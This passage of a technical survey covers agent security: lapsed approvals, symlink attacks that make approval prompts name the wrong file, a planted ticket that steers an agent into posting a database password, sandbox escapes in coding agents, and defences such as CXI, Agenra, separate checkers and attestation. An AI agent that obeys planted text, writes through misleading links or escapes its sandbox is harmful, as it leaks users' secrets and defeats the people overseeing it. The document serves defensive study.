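| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

A notice worked well with the three stronger models, but a status tool helps only if the model uses it. GPT-5.6 Sol queried the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12. Neither the notice nor the tool covers an approval that lapses after the model's last step. In LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, the model requests a write, a person approves it later, and the framework then carries it out without checking the current state. After an owner's change, all 28 writes that reached this point were carried out without authority. In matching runs with the new check, the service refused all 28.

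Checking again just before the write is not enough. In another test, a program queried the approval service and the ticket service and then sent the change. The program stopped if the approval had already lapsed when it checked. But when the approval lapsed between the second check and the write, the change went through in all 15 runs. In the protected design, the ticket service accepted a change only with a reservation, a single-use permit from the approval service. The approval service refused to issue a reservation in all 15 runs because the approval had lapsed.

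The protected services allowed no unauthorised change in any of the tests, but this result was partly built in, because the scoring applied the same policy as the service. The tests show that the software enforces a stated policy, but not that the policy lists every fact that matters. Santos-Grueiro also checked his central claims with the proof program Lean. The proofs assume that every change passes through the protected service and that the services supplying the facts report them accurately.

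An agent can continue its work after an action is refused. In a test with software releases, the three stronger models had approval to publish to production, but the owner withdrew it without telling them. The service refused the release. In 11 of 12 runs, the agent then published to a separately approved test environment, as its instructions allowed. In the other run, it stopped.

### An approval for one file and a write to another

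An approval can also fail when the agent acts on it immediately, if the action differs from what the user approved. In 2026, two security companies independently found that symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, can cause this in widely used coding agents.

Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes an attack in which a malicious project contains a link disguised as an ordinary settings file. The link points to a sensitive file outside the project. The project's instructions tell the agent to add a line to the settings file, and the approval prompt shows that file's harmless-looking name. When the user approves, the operating system follows the link and changes the sensitive file, which can give the attacker access to the user's account. In Claude Code, the model's written reasoning identified the real target, but the approval prompt didn't mention it.

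Three of the six products that Wiz tested did not wait for the user's approval. Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer changed the file and then offered to undo the change, and Augment changed it without asking. The Hacker News reported no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) points a similar link at the agent's own configuration. The project's instructions lead the agent to propose copying an apparent media file to another folder. The file contains settings that add a tool server, and the destination is a link to the file where the agent keeps such settings. When the agent next starts, the harness runs the attacker's server with the user's rights. The agents' own file tools warn about sensitive locations, but the copy goes through the shell, where the approval prompt shows only the command as written.

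The vendors' responses differed, as the table shows. It gives the position when each company published its findings.

| Product | Response to GhostApproval | Response to SymJack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic rejected the report; current versions warn about links | Anthropic rejected the report, but a later version shows more about the target |
| Cursor | Fixed it in version 3.0 | Declined the report as a duplicate |
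| Google's Antigravity and Gemini CLI | Google fixed Antigravity | Google declined to treat it as a vulnerability |
| Amazon Q Developer | Amazon fixed it in language server 1.69.0 | Not tested |
| Augment, Windsurf | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet | Not tested |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | Not tested | OpenAI declined, because the user approves the copy |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, xAI's Grok Build | Not tested | No reply yet |

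Anthropic told Wiz that the case is outside its threat model, because the user first trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Anthropic also argues from the user's trust when it discusses server lists in trusted projects, but that argument is weaker here because in GhostApproval the write lands outside the trusted folder. The argument from approval assumes that the user knew what they were approving, but the prompt had named a different file. Wiz also makes this objection, but treats the question as one of design philosophy that it can't settle. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*, Wiz belongs to Google, whose Antigravity was among the products Wiz tested.

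Anthropic also says it added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the two accounts conflict. Adversa AI found no warning for copies to the project's configuration in version 2.1.128 and a partial one in version 2.1.129. For the project's server list, the new warning named the link but not the file it pointed to.

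An accurate approval prompt helps only if someone reads it. Adversa AI points out that nobody does in automated runs, so SymJack often works without a click.

### Consent integrity

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes consent integrity, a general rule for approval prompts. The rule comes from digital signatures and from hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to digital money. A wallet shows each payment on its own screen because malicious software on the computer could show the user a different one. With an agent, the untrusted part is the agent itself, which often writes the description the user approves.

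Under Weng's rule, a separate program called a mediator intercepts the action and works out its effects from the action itself. The prompt shows facts such as these:

- which network addresses the action contacts
- whether it runs downloaded code or reads credentials
- whether it deletes data for good or gains extra rights
- whether it writes outside the project.

If the mediator can't determine what an action does, the prompt has to include a statement that the effect is unknown. The user's answer also has to come through a channel that the agent can't imitate or use. The mediator then ties the approval to a hash of the exact action and refuses to carry out any other action under that approval.

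Weng built the part that analyses actions and the part that compares hashes. He assumed the rest, including that every action passes through the mediator, and did not test a commercial agent. The hash comparison refused all three actions that he swapped after approval, which shows only that the comparison works. The analysis faced two independent collections of commands:

| Collection | Number of commands | Result |
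|---|---|---|
| Known ways to misuse ordinary programs | 1,330 | 90% caused a warning, 10% passed without one |
| Examples of normal use | 28,798 | 4.1% passed without a prompt, and the mediator couldn't interpret 87% |

Both results depend on the same list of trusted programs. Every misuse that passed without a warning went through a program on the list, and most of the normal commands the mediator couldn't interpret used programs that weren't on it. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through. A developer who sees a prompt for 96% of ordinary commands will probably stop reading the prompts, and each one also adds a delay during which files can change.

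As with server lists, a hash of the command's text alone is not enough. The mediator would also have to hash the real target of any link and the content of any script the command names, and make sure neither changes before the command runs.

### Four repairs and their costs

Before deciding whether to allow a write or asking the user, the harness can follow every link to find the real target, then show the user where the write will land. For the harness's own file tools, this takes one quick lookup, though developers who use links for good reasons will see some extra warnings. Shell commands are much harder, because the harness has to predict which files a command will change, and Weng's results show how often such predictions fail. A sandbox that blocks writes outside the project is more reliable for shell commands, but it doesn't protect the agent's configuration files inside the project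 unless it covers those too. Resolving the target first also doesn't stop someone from redirecting the link after the user has seen the prompt.

The harness can read the file once, then hash and use those same bytes. In the timeline above, it would have run the reviewed script regardless of what the developer downloaded. Keeping an open file handle, the operating system's reference to a particular file, takes less space than keeping a copy of the bytes. The handle still points to the original file if someone puts another file under the same name or redirects a link. But it doesn't stop anyone from changing the file's contents, so a private copy is safer.

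The copy has to be kept where the attacker can't write. If the attacker's process runs under the same account, that means keeping the copy under a different one. The copy also has to include any other files the script loads. One drawback is that the agent may run a version the maintainers have since replaced.

**A service can combine the check and the action in one operation.** For example, it can accept the request "close the ticket if it is still at version 7" and refuse it if the version has changed. Nobody can then change the ticket between the comparison and the write. The drawback is that requests fail when several agents try to change the same item. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, 16 programs tried to change one ticket at the same version. One succeeded, and the other 15 would have had to read the ticket again and obtain a new approval. A lock that reserves the ticket would avoid these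 failures, but everyone else would have to wait if the agent held it while the model generated a response. Combining two tools into one has a different disadvantage, because the model can no longer use the first result to decide on the second step.

**Rechecking authority when the action takes effect.** Commit-time authorisation takes little computing time. In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, his program took on average less than a millisecond longer than a simpler program that enforced the same policy, in a sequence of about 50 milliseconds. Most of the effort goes into changing every service that makes lasting changes and listing the facts on which each approval depends. If the list is too short, the service accepts actions it should refuse, and if it is too long, harmless changes to the listed facts block the agent. For example, when an approval covered the whole version of a ticket, a change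 to a field the agent had never read caused a refusal.

When approvals and tickets belong to different services, the ticket service can't freeze the approval service's records while it writes. Santos-Grueiro's ticket service therefore relies on reservations from the approval service. Each reservation is valid for one exact change, can be used once and soon expires. If the owner withdraws the approval after a reservation has been issued, the change can still go through until the reservation expires. But if the time limit is very short, changes can't finish before it runs out. On a desktop computer with 16 workers in one program, almost no changes finished in time with a limit of 100 milliseconds, even when each worker had its own ticket. With a limit of one second, nearly 99% did.

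## What if the state is intact but an attacker's text steers the agent?

Suppose every defence described so far works on the example agent. The harness verifies the settings file and its version number, compares the ticket server's tool definitions with the approved hashes, and ties each approval to an exact action. The developer asks the agent to investigate ticket 42 and reply to the person who reported it. The rules allow replies without confirmation because the team sends dozens a day.

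An outsider wrote ticket 42. It describes a plausible login bug and asks for the project's configuration in the reply, so that the reporter can confirm the cause. The agent reads the configuration file, which contains a database password, and posts it in a public reply.

Every check passes. Nobody has changed the settings, the tool definitions or the stored approval, and the history records exactly what happened. The rules permit reading the file and sending the reply. A content writer who could write only to a ticket has obtained the password through calls that the developer had allowed.

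An agent whose state is intact runs on the rules, tools and records that people approved, but it can still take an action that wasn't wanted by anyone entitled to decide how it uses its permissions.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in a system folder, so the operating system let the compiler write anywhere in that folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

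A hash of the compiler would have matched before and after the accident. Hardy blames the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the customer's rights to write debugging output and its own to write statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which rights to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority.

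Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives the right to use it. Users would hand the compiler a capability for their output file instead of its name. Someone with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, so they can't direct the compiler to it.

Capabilities alone help an agent less than they help the compiler. The compiler's fixed code decides which capability to use for statistics and which for debugging output, but an agent's model makes such choices after reading the attacker's text. If the agent has one capability for reading the configuration and another for replying to ticket 42, planted text can lead it to use both.

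Two papers on agents define "confused deputy" differently. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term whenever injected content leads an agent to use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it only when the user lacks a permission that the agent has. Its example is a user who asks for all employees' salaries, which the agent can look up with its administrative rights. Checking each action against the user's own permissions would stop the salary request but not the reply to ticket 42, because the developer is allowed to read the configuration and reply to tickets.

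### Biba's rule

Kenneth Biba had worked on a more general form of the problem in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. His best-known rule is that less trusted data must not influence more trusted data. Every program and data item has an integrity level, written il. A program s may read an item o only if the item is at least as trustworthy as the program, il(s) ≤ il(o), and may change it only if the item is no more trustworthy than the program, il(o) ≤ il(s).

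A strict version of the rule would prevent the example agent from fixing reported bugs, because it can't read ticket 42 at the developer's level and can't edit the code at the outsider's level. A milder version lets a program read less trusted data but then lowers the program's level, so the agent could read the ticket but would lose its right to edit the project. To be useful, the agent needs an exception that lets it take one fact from the ticket, such as the name of the faulty file, without letting the rest of the text affect what the agent does.

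Enforcing such rules needs a reference monitor, a component that decides whether to allow each access. MITRE requires that every access pass through the monitor, that nobody unauthorised can alter it, and that its behaviour be provably correct.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes a design with this kind of exception, called CXI for short. It distinguishes five things:

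- **Trusted state (T)** includes the user's request, the policy, the list of tools and recorded approvals.
- **Writable context (W)** is anything an attacker could have written or influenced, such as tickets, web pages, logs and memories.
- **Protected fields (X)** are the parts of a tool call that select, authorise or shape its effect. Examples are the tool, the operation, the recipient, the file path and the approval status.
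- **A typed release (D)** is one checked value that may pass from writable context into one particular protected field.
- **Opaque data (O)** is text that the agent may copy, for instance into a comment, but that carries no authority.

The main rule is

W ↛ X unless W → D → X.

Untrusted text can reach a protected field only through a release for that field. A similar rule covers the decision to make the call at all, including retries and scheduling. CXI tracks what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. A tool's name comes from the trusted list, but the choice of that tool counts as untrusted if the ticket led the model to it.

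Suppose ticket 42 names the faulty file. The model proposes the file's path, which still counts as untrusted. Trusted code then converts the path to a standard form, checks it against the project and the policy, and issues a release that lets the agent use it only as the file path of the edit, not to choose a tool or a command. If the ticket also contains a claim that the maintainers have approved the change, the harness rejects it because the approval field accepts only trusted approval records.

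A path is easy to check, but the content of a bug fix has to depend on the ticket. For patches, database queries and shell commands, CXI therefore requires approval of the exact effect. For a patch, this covers the version of the project it applies to, the files it changes, their old and new contents, and the targets of any links. A separate program, the validator, decides whether to approve the effect. CXI ensures that the actual effect matches the approved one, but it can't stop an effect that the validator should have rejected but approved.

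The harness then handles each proposed call in six steps:

1. It converts the call into a standard record, called the manifest.
2. It checks that every protected field has a permitted source.
3. It checks that the effect of any patch, query or command matches the approved one.
4. It checks that a permit exists for making this call.
5. It marks the permit as used, which gives the call clearance to run.
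6. It runs the tool through the protected route.

The source check in step 2 is hard because a model normally reads trusted and untrusted text together. If the harness runs an open model, it can generate each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted state and the releases for that field. With a commercial model, the harness uses one request to extract facts from the untrusted text and other requests, which don't include that text, to fill in the protected fields. The harness can't inspect what happens inside the provider's system.

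### CXI's tests and costs

Many harnesses check that a tool call has the right fields and that each holds the right type of value. In 192 test cases, this check alone stopped none of the unauthorised actions. CXI stopped all of them and still allowed the harmless calls.

The models often proposed actions that the policy didn't allow. In three adversarial tests, 21%, 65% and 78% of proposals contained an unauthorised field. None of these proposals was executed. In the 65% case, explaining the policy in the prompt reduced the share to 22%, so the gate was still needed.

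Santos-Grueiro also tested simpler designs on 20 attacks. Tracking the source of each argument stopped 12. Permissions for individual fields, without a record of used permits, stopped 10. A design with that record but no check on the fields stopped 8. CXI stopped all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions.

In a test with 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through. The tasks ended as follows:

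| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed safely | 231 |
| The harness could not interpret the model's output | 73 |
| The proposed effect had no authorisation | 61 |
| The action ran with authorisation but did not complete the task | 35 |

Each test case specified in advance which fields needed protection, so, as with commit-time authorisation, the results don't show that a policy written for another project would be complete.

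Open models need little extra computing time, with the part that hides untrusted text taking about 0.16 milliseconds per case. Commercial models took 9 to 15 seconds per request, because reading and filling in fields require separate calls. Writing the policy takes much more work. Covering 24 kinds of action meant classifying 149 fields and writing 141 tests for the validators. An audit of the first version found 18 problems, half of them serious. The problems included approvals in ordinary language, and data that could change a program's behaviour but that the policy didn't mark as able to do so.

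CXI might still allow the reply to ticket 42. The developer asked for a reply to that ticket, so the tool, the ticket number and the call have authority. If the policy treats the text of a reply as opaque data, the agent may put the password in it. CXI doesn't control where confidential data may go. It controls only what untrusted data can influence, and the password came from a trusted file.

### Agenra

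Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language that covers confidentiality too. In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The application stores each tool result, and the agent refers to it by a handle. A reference monitor checks every call against several kinds of rule:

- **Sensitivity.** The report is confidential, and only public data may go to the mail tool.
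- **Origin.** The message must come from a tool called Sanitize, which selects the public fields. Identical text from another tool doesn't qualify.
- **Recipient.** The address must match the result of a designated directory lookup. An address in a document can't replace it.
- **Quota.** The user's permissions and the application's own limit each allow one attempt, and a failed attempt counts.
- **Approval.** A reviewer can be required to approve the exact call, for one use.

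Each value has a label with a sensitivity s, a set of categories C and a trust mark t. When a call combines two values, the monitor computes

(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂).

The result of combining two values is as sensitive as the more sensitive one, and is trusted only if both are trusted. Adding public text to a private report therefore doesn't make the report public.

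For ticket 42, the developer's team could label the configuration confidential and allow only public data in replies. The monitor would then block the reply, whatever the ticket said. But if the model writes a reply in its own words, the reply has to inherit the labels of everything the model has read. Otherwise the monitor could treat the password as new, public text.

Quotas make it easy to break a policy while editing it. Suppose an agent has one permission to delete B once and a second to delete A once, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. If someone extends the first permission to cover A or B, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission and can no longer delete B. The agent can also now delete A twice. Agenra checks whether an edit keeps every previously allowed sequence of calls working. On 51 edits that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, it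 certified all 21 that kept those sequences working and none of the other 30. An edit can pass this check and still be unsafe. For example, raising the send quota passed but allowed a second message.

### What Agenra's proofs cover

The monitor's core is a compiled program written in Lean, and the proofs are about functions that run in the live system. Lean checks the proofs for central operations such as testing origins, spending quotas and using up approvals, but some of the broader arguments are on paper. The table lists each result with what the application has to supply.

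| Subject | What the proofs establish | What the application must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and quotas | Both permission lists cover every admitted effect, and no permission exceeds its quota | Tools have only the effects they declare |
| Looked-up addresses | Each address came from the designated lookup, and a conflicting result disables it for that task | The directory returns the correct address |
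| Origin of an argument | The named tool produced it, or a permitted operation passed it on | The tool does what its name promises |
| Confidentiality | For supported operations, confidential data reaches a public destination only after an approved release step | Labels are correct, tools declare all the data they use, and release steps remove the secrets |
| Approval | Each protected call uses up one matching approval before the tool runs | The right person issued the approval and judged correctly |

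The proofs assume that calls run one at a time and that every relevant call passes through the monitor. They don't cover the Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to the core and starts the tools. The boundary between agent and monitor also relies on objects inside a Python process, which doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code, so a malicious plug-in in that process might get around the monitor.

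The application also has to translate the user's request into the right rules. The policy in the first trials had no origin rule for the message. Shivakumar and colleagues later found five calls from those trials that this policy would have admitted but the new origin rule rejects. The new rule still allowed an attacker's text to go through Sanitize and then to Alice. Another rule prevents this by requiring Sanitize's input to come from the private report.

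In the trials, fixed attacks led an unprotected agent to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs with the model Qwen and in 1 of 20 with Hermes. Agenra reduced both figures to zero, as did a simpler guard written by hand for this task. With or without a guard, Qwen completed the task in only 5 of 20 runs under attack and Hermes in 10 of 20, though both models completed all five runs without an attack. In separate tests with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without protection, so those tests show no benefit from Agenra.

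### Instructions, data, judgement and tools

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a compiler. Just as a correct compiler produces a program that does what the source code specifies, a secure agent should carry out what the user intended. The paper calls this intent-to-execution integrity and divides it into four properties.

| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation | Protection available |
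|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction | An agent summarising an email forwards files because the email says so | Strong, if the plan comes only from the user's request |
| Data-flow integrity | Sensitive data goes only to permitted destinations | A report to a teammate includes stored credentials | Strong, if someone writes suitable rules for every tool |
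| Judgement integrity | Irrelevant text does not change a decision | A paper's praise of itself earns it a better review | No guarantee |
| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what it declares | An image-making skill copies the user's login key | Partial, through sandboxes and code analysis |

CXI and Agenra mainly address instructions and data flow, and both trust the tools. Protecting against signed tools that misbehave requires the other defences described earlier, such as limiting the data those tools receive.

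Judgement integrity has an exact definition. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Let δ be added text that wouldn't change the correct answer. Then for every such δ,

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

Suppose the developer asks the agent to rank tickets by urgency, and one reporter describes a spelling mistake in alarming language. That language shouldn't change the ranking, but the harness can't hide the ticket's text from the model, because the text is the evidence for the decision. The harness also can't check the ranking the way it checks a recipient against a list, because it would need to have the correct ranking already. Testing a few rewordings can expose a weakness, but it can't cover every possible δ.

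The definition also doesn't cover lies about relevant facts. Suppose the reporter falsely claims that the bug exposes customers' data, which would justify a high rank if it were true. An agent that ignores irrelevant wording could still believe this claim, so it might need to investigate. The harness can limit the damage from a bad judgement, for instance by letting the agent suggest a ranking while a person decides which fix to release.

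### The cost of ignoring untrusted content

The strongest protection for instructions is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Qu and colleagues say that CaMeL, which works this way, fully enforces both instruction and data-flow integrity. They warn that such designs severely restrict tasks whose next step depends on a tool's output, but they don't measure how much.

How much usefulness the agent loses depends on the request. It loses none on "Run the tests and send me the result", because the steps are known in advance. "Fix the file named in ticket 42" needs one value from the ticket, which a typed release can supply. "Do whatever ticket 42 requires" involves planning from the ticket, and an agent that can't do that has to refuse or ask the developer for a plan.

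CXI's coding test gives a rough idea of how much a less rigid design interferes with an agent's work. In 61 of 400 tasks, or 15%, the agent proposed an action with an unauthorised effect. Some of these refusals may have been correct, so the figure doesn't measure lost usefulness. Uninterpretable output was a larger problem, affecting 73 tasks, though a more reliable model might avoid many of these failures.

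### A failure of integrity or of authorisation?

There is a good case for calling the reply to ticket 42 an integrity failure. MITRE counts supplying false data to a program among the threats to its integrity, and compares indirect attacks to poison hidden in food. It says that protecting against them requires knowing the original source of the information and the path it took. On this view, the checks on the example agent covered too little, because they tested the settings and tools but not the ticket, which also affected the agent's behaviour.

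However, the ticket was intact. Its author wrote every word, the server delivered it unchanged, and no approved version existed for comparison. The mistake was to let someone with no rights over the project decide how the agent used the developer's rights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats planted instructions as a way to bypass authorisation, and argues that filtering malicious text does not fix the underlying problem. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) reports an experiment in which the attacker held the secret used to sign permissions. An independent policy check contained the attack, but the signed token alone did not. The experiment used a single random seed, so the evidence is limited.

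The authorisation view is more useful to the developer, because no improvement to the hashes would have stopped the reply, but a rule against confidential data in public replies could have. Limits on authority aren't enough by themselves, though, since the agent often needs to send some messages and change some files. The system also has to take account of untrusted influence, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues.

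CXI and Agenra do this by recording where values came from. Like PerMIT's labels and Agenra's count of messages sent, those records are agent state and need protection from other processes running under the developer's account.

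## Where should the checker run, and what should follow a failed check?

The checker is a file on disk and a process in memory, so an attacker who can change it can make every check pass. Moving it further from the agent puts it out of reach of more attackers, but makes it slower and harder to maintain, and gives it less information about what happens on the agent's machine.

### Inside the harness

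A checker takes the least time and setup if it runs in the harness. Claude Code watches its own settings files, and Anthropic says the harness can run a hook whenever one of them changes. A team could use that hook to compare each changed file's hash with an approved one, which takes almost no time and needs no extra infrastructure.

Such a check can work against content writers and project writers, as long as a sandbox keeps the agent and its commands away from the harness's files. It fails against a same-account process, which can remove the hook from the user's settings before a session starts or make the developer start an altered copy of the harness. A plug-in running inside the harness's process can also interfere with the checker directly.

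*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a check of this kind. Before the agent's model runs, a monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the standing instructions with approved values, and stops if any differ. According to the paper, signing the result would add nothing, because no separate party produces the measurement. The simulated check runs once, when a request first arrives, so it would miss anything swapped later.

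### A separate process: OpenParallax

OpenParallax, the open-source agent discussed earlier, runs the checker in a separate process from the agent. The agent process holds the conversation with the model but can't open files or run commands. It can reach only the model provider and the engine, the process that holds the tools, the checks and the log. When the model proposes an action such as deleting a file, only the engine can carry it out.

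The engine first applies protections compiled into the program, which block all access to its main configuration file and its log. A proposed action then goes through up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules allow an action, deny it or pass it on, depending on its type and the file it concerns.
2. A set of 37 patterns for dangerous commands runs alongside a small trained classifier, and either can block the action.
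3. A separate model judges unclear cases without knowing the conversation, by default at most 100 times a day.
4. The user decides. If nobody answers within five minutes, the engine refuses.

An error at any stage also blocks the action.

Fokou tested the engine assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely. His test program sent 280 harmful tool calls and 50 legitimate ones straight to the engine, without using the agent's model.

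| Configuration | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The default configuration skips the classifier for seven types of action, including writing files and sending email, and uses the separate model instead. The classifier had learned to recognise planted instructions in text, so it often flagged ordinary files and emails as attacks. It caused 14 of the 18 wrongly blocked calls.

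The three harmful calls that weren't blocked deleted a temporary file, sent data to a plausible address and listed the system's environment variables. The separate model classified them as harmless because it wasn't given the user's request. Fokou withholds that context deliberately so that text planted in the conversation can't influence the verdict.

Fokou designed the system, the attacks and the scoring himself. Early tests exposed gaps, such as missing rules for credential files, and he reports the results he got after closing them. The 98.9% therefore measures how well the improved rules handle attacks he had thought of, and a new attack might succeed more often. Zero false alarms in only 50 legitimate calls is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. He has released the test cases, so others can repeat the test.

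When real models chose the actions, three of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposed none of the harmful calls, even without the engine. The engine matters when a model does propose one, as a small Qwen model did in a brief manual test.

The test excludes attackers who run code on the laptop outside the agent, alter the engine's program or compromise the channel between the engine and the user. These attackers include other processes running under the same account. On Linux, such processes can usually read the environment variable containing the random token that the engine uses to recognise the agent process. Fokou also excludes floods of individually permitted actions and attempts to persuade the user to do harm.

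Running the checker as a separate process adds little overhead, but some of the checks are slow. The fixed rules take less than a millisecond, while the classifier's stage typically takes 1.9 seconds and the separate model 2.1 seconds. Fokou attributes most of the classifier's delay to the way the program loads it and expects to reduce the delay to less than 50 milliseconds.

### When a program outside the sandbox trusts the agent's files

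Sandboxing an agent doesn't isolate the files it writes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that the security company Pillar Security found ways out of the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe.

In Cursor, for example, the agent could edit the copy of the Python interpreter in a project's folder. Cursor's Python extension, which runs outside the sandbox, looks for interpreters and starts the ones it finds, so the agent's code ran with the developer's full rights even though the agent itself stayed in the sandbox.

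Cohen and colleagues group their seven findings under four causes:

- **Incomplete lists of forbidden operations.** Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed everything that its designers hadn't thought to block.
- **Project files that start programs.** Besides the Python case, the agent could write hooks or editor tasks that ran outside the sandbox later.
- **Commands approved by name.** Codex treated one git command as read-only, although some of its options have other effects.
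- **Powerful background services.** Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach Docker, a service for running isolated programs, which could act outside the agent's sandbox.

The vendors fixed five of the seven flaws. Google lowered the severity of the two Antigravity flaws because it considered them difficult to exploit. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handover, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. However, the fixes confirm that several of the flaws were real.

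OpenParallax's design wouldn't necessarily prevent such an attack, because its engine would evaluate the edit as a change to a project file, and another program would then run the edited file. Checking the file's hash in the harness wouldn't help either if the agent was allowed to edit it. The check has to happen where the file is used, so the Python extension would have to either refuse an interpreter that the agent had written or run it inside the same sandbox. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file, and asking for approval before the agent changes anything that the host runs automatically.

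### A separate account

A small system service under its own account can hold the approved hashes, the root of the memory's hash tree and the token for the ticket system. Programs running under the developer's account can't read or change these. When the agent answers a ticket, the harness sends the reply to the service, which checks it and adds the token. A process under the developer's account that bypasses the harness therefore doesn't have the token.

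That process can still send requests that look like the harness's, so the service has to judge each request by what it would do rather than by who appears to have sent it. The Docker finding shows the risk when a service with more rights than the agent accepts requests it should refuse. An administrator also has to install and update the service, and anyone with administrator rights can replace it.

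### A separate machine

A host administrator on the laptop can't change a reference value on another machine, but may be able to make the harness ignore it. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, for example, describes how an organisation can keep Claude Code's settings on Anthropic's servers. The harness fetches them at the start of a session and every hour after that, and stores a copy in the user's home folder so that it can start without waiting for the fetch.

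If a user edits that copy, the edited settings apply from start-up until the next successful fetch, according to an earlier edition of the guide, *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)*. Anthropic therefore considers a settings file on the laptop safer than settings fetched from its servers if the employer manages the laptop, because the operating system can stop the user from changing the file.

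A checker on a separate machine gives firmer protection when the action also happens on that machine. The ticket service can refuse an unauthorised reply no matter what runs on the laptop, but it can't stop a local process from deleting the developer's files. Using a separate machine also makes the developer depend on the network, and someone has to run and secure that machine.

### Measured start-up and remote attestation

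Special hardware can reveal that a host administrator has replaced the checker. During a measured start-up, each program hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip combines each new hash h with the value R already in one of its registers:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ h)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. Like the last hash in a hash chain, the final value depends on everything loaded and the order in which it was loaded. If someone has altered the checker, the value differs from the expected one.

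In remote attestation, the chip signs a record of these values for someone elsewhere. Suppose the ticket system accepts the agent only from a laptop running approved software:

1. A verifier sends the laptop a new random number.
2. The chip signs the register values together with that number.
3. The verifier checks the signature, the number and the chip maker's statement that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, then compares the values with those of the approved software.
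4. The ticket system receives the result and decides whether to accept the agent.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried this with a program that imitates a TPM. His verifier accepted a good record, detected a change to the value identifying the model, and rejected both a replayed old record and a forged agent result attached to a genuine record. As he acknowledges, an imitation chip can't demonstrate hardware protection, and the value identifying the model was a placeholder, not a hash of a real model.

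A start-up record doesn't cover what happens afterwards. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, also protects a program while it runs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes it as an isolated region that even the operating system can't read or modify.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built a system called Omega on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. It runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine, where the agents have the lowest privilege level and the program that checks their actions has a higher one. Omega combines measurements of the agent's program, its model and other components into one signed identity. Even a cloud operator with full control of the host can't alter the checks without being detected.

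Omega runs its agents in one shared protected virtual machine because starting a separate one for each agent would take about 18 seconds each time. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and side channels (information leaked through effects such as timing) from the attacks they consider. *VET Your Agent* (2025) warns that attackers have extracted keys from such hardware, and someone with a signing key could produce false records. The developer also has to trust the chip maker and the verifier.

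### Tools added after the start

If an agent's tools are fixed before it starts, the signed record can include a hash of each one. A service could then confirm that the agent has exactly those tools and that nobody has changed them. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, present this as speculative. They add that the record would not show whether the tools suit the task or are free of flaws.

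A verifier also learns little from a hash if the supplier keeps the code secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a workaround in which a language model inside an enclave examines the secret code and issues a score tied to the code's hash. The verifier then relies on the model's judgement of the code.

Agents can also add tools while they work. If an agent connects to a new server after the laptop produces its record, the record is still genuine but no longer describes the agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka know of no deployed solution.

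*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests cancelling the agent's credentials whenever its configuration changes. That configuration includes the agent's memory, so taken literally, every saved note would require a new authorisation. Zhou's certificates avoid this by leaving memory out. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes another option, a gate in the harness that admits a new server only if it presents a signed clearance and then allows only listed tools.

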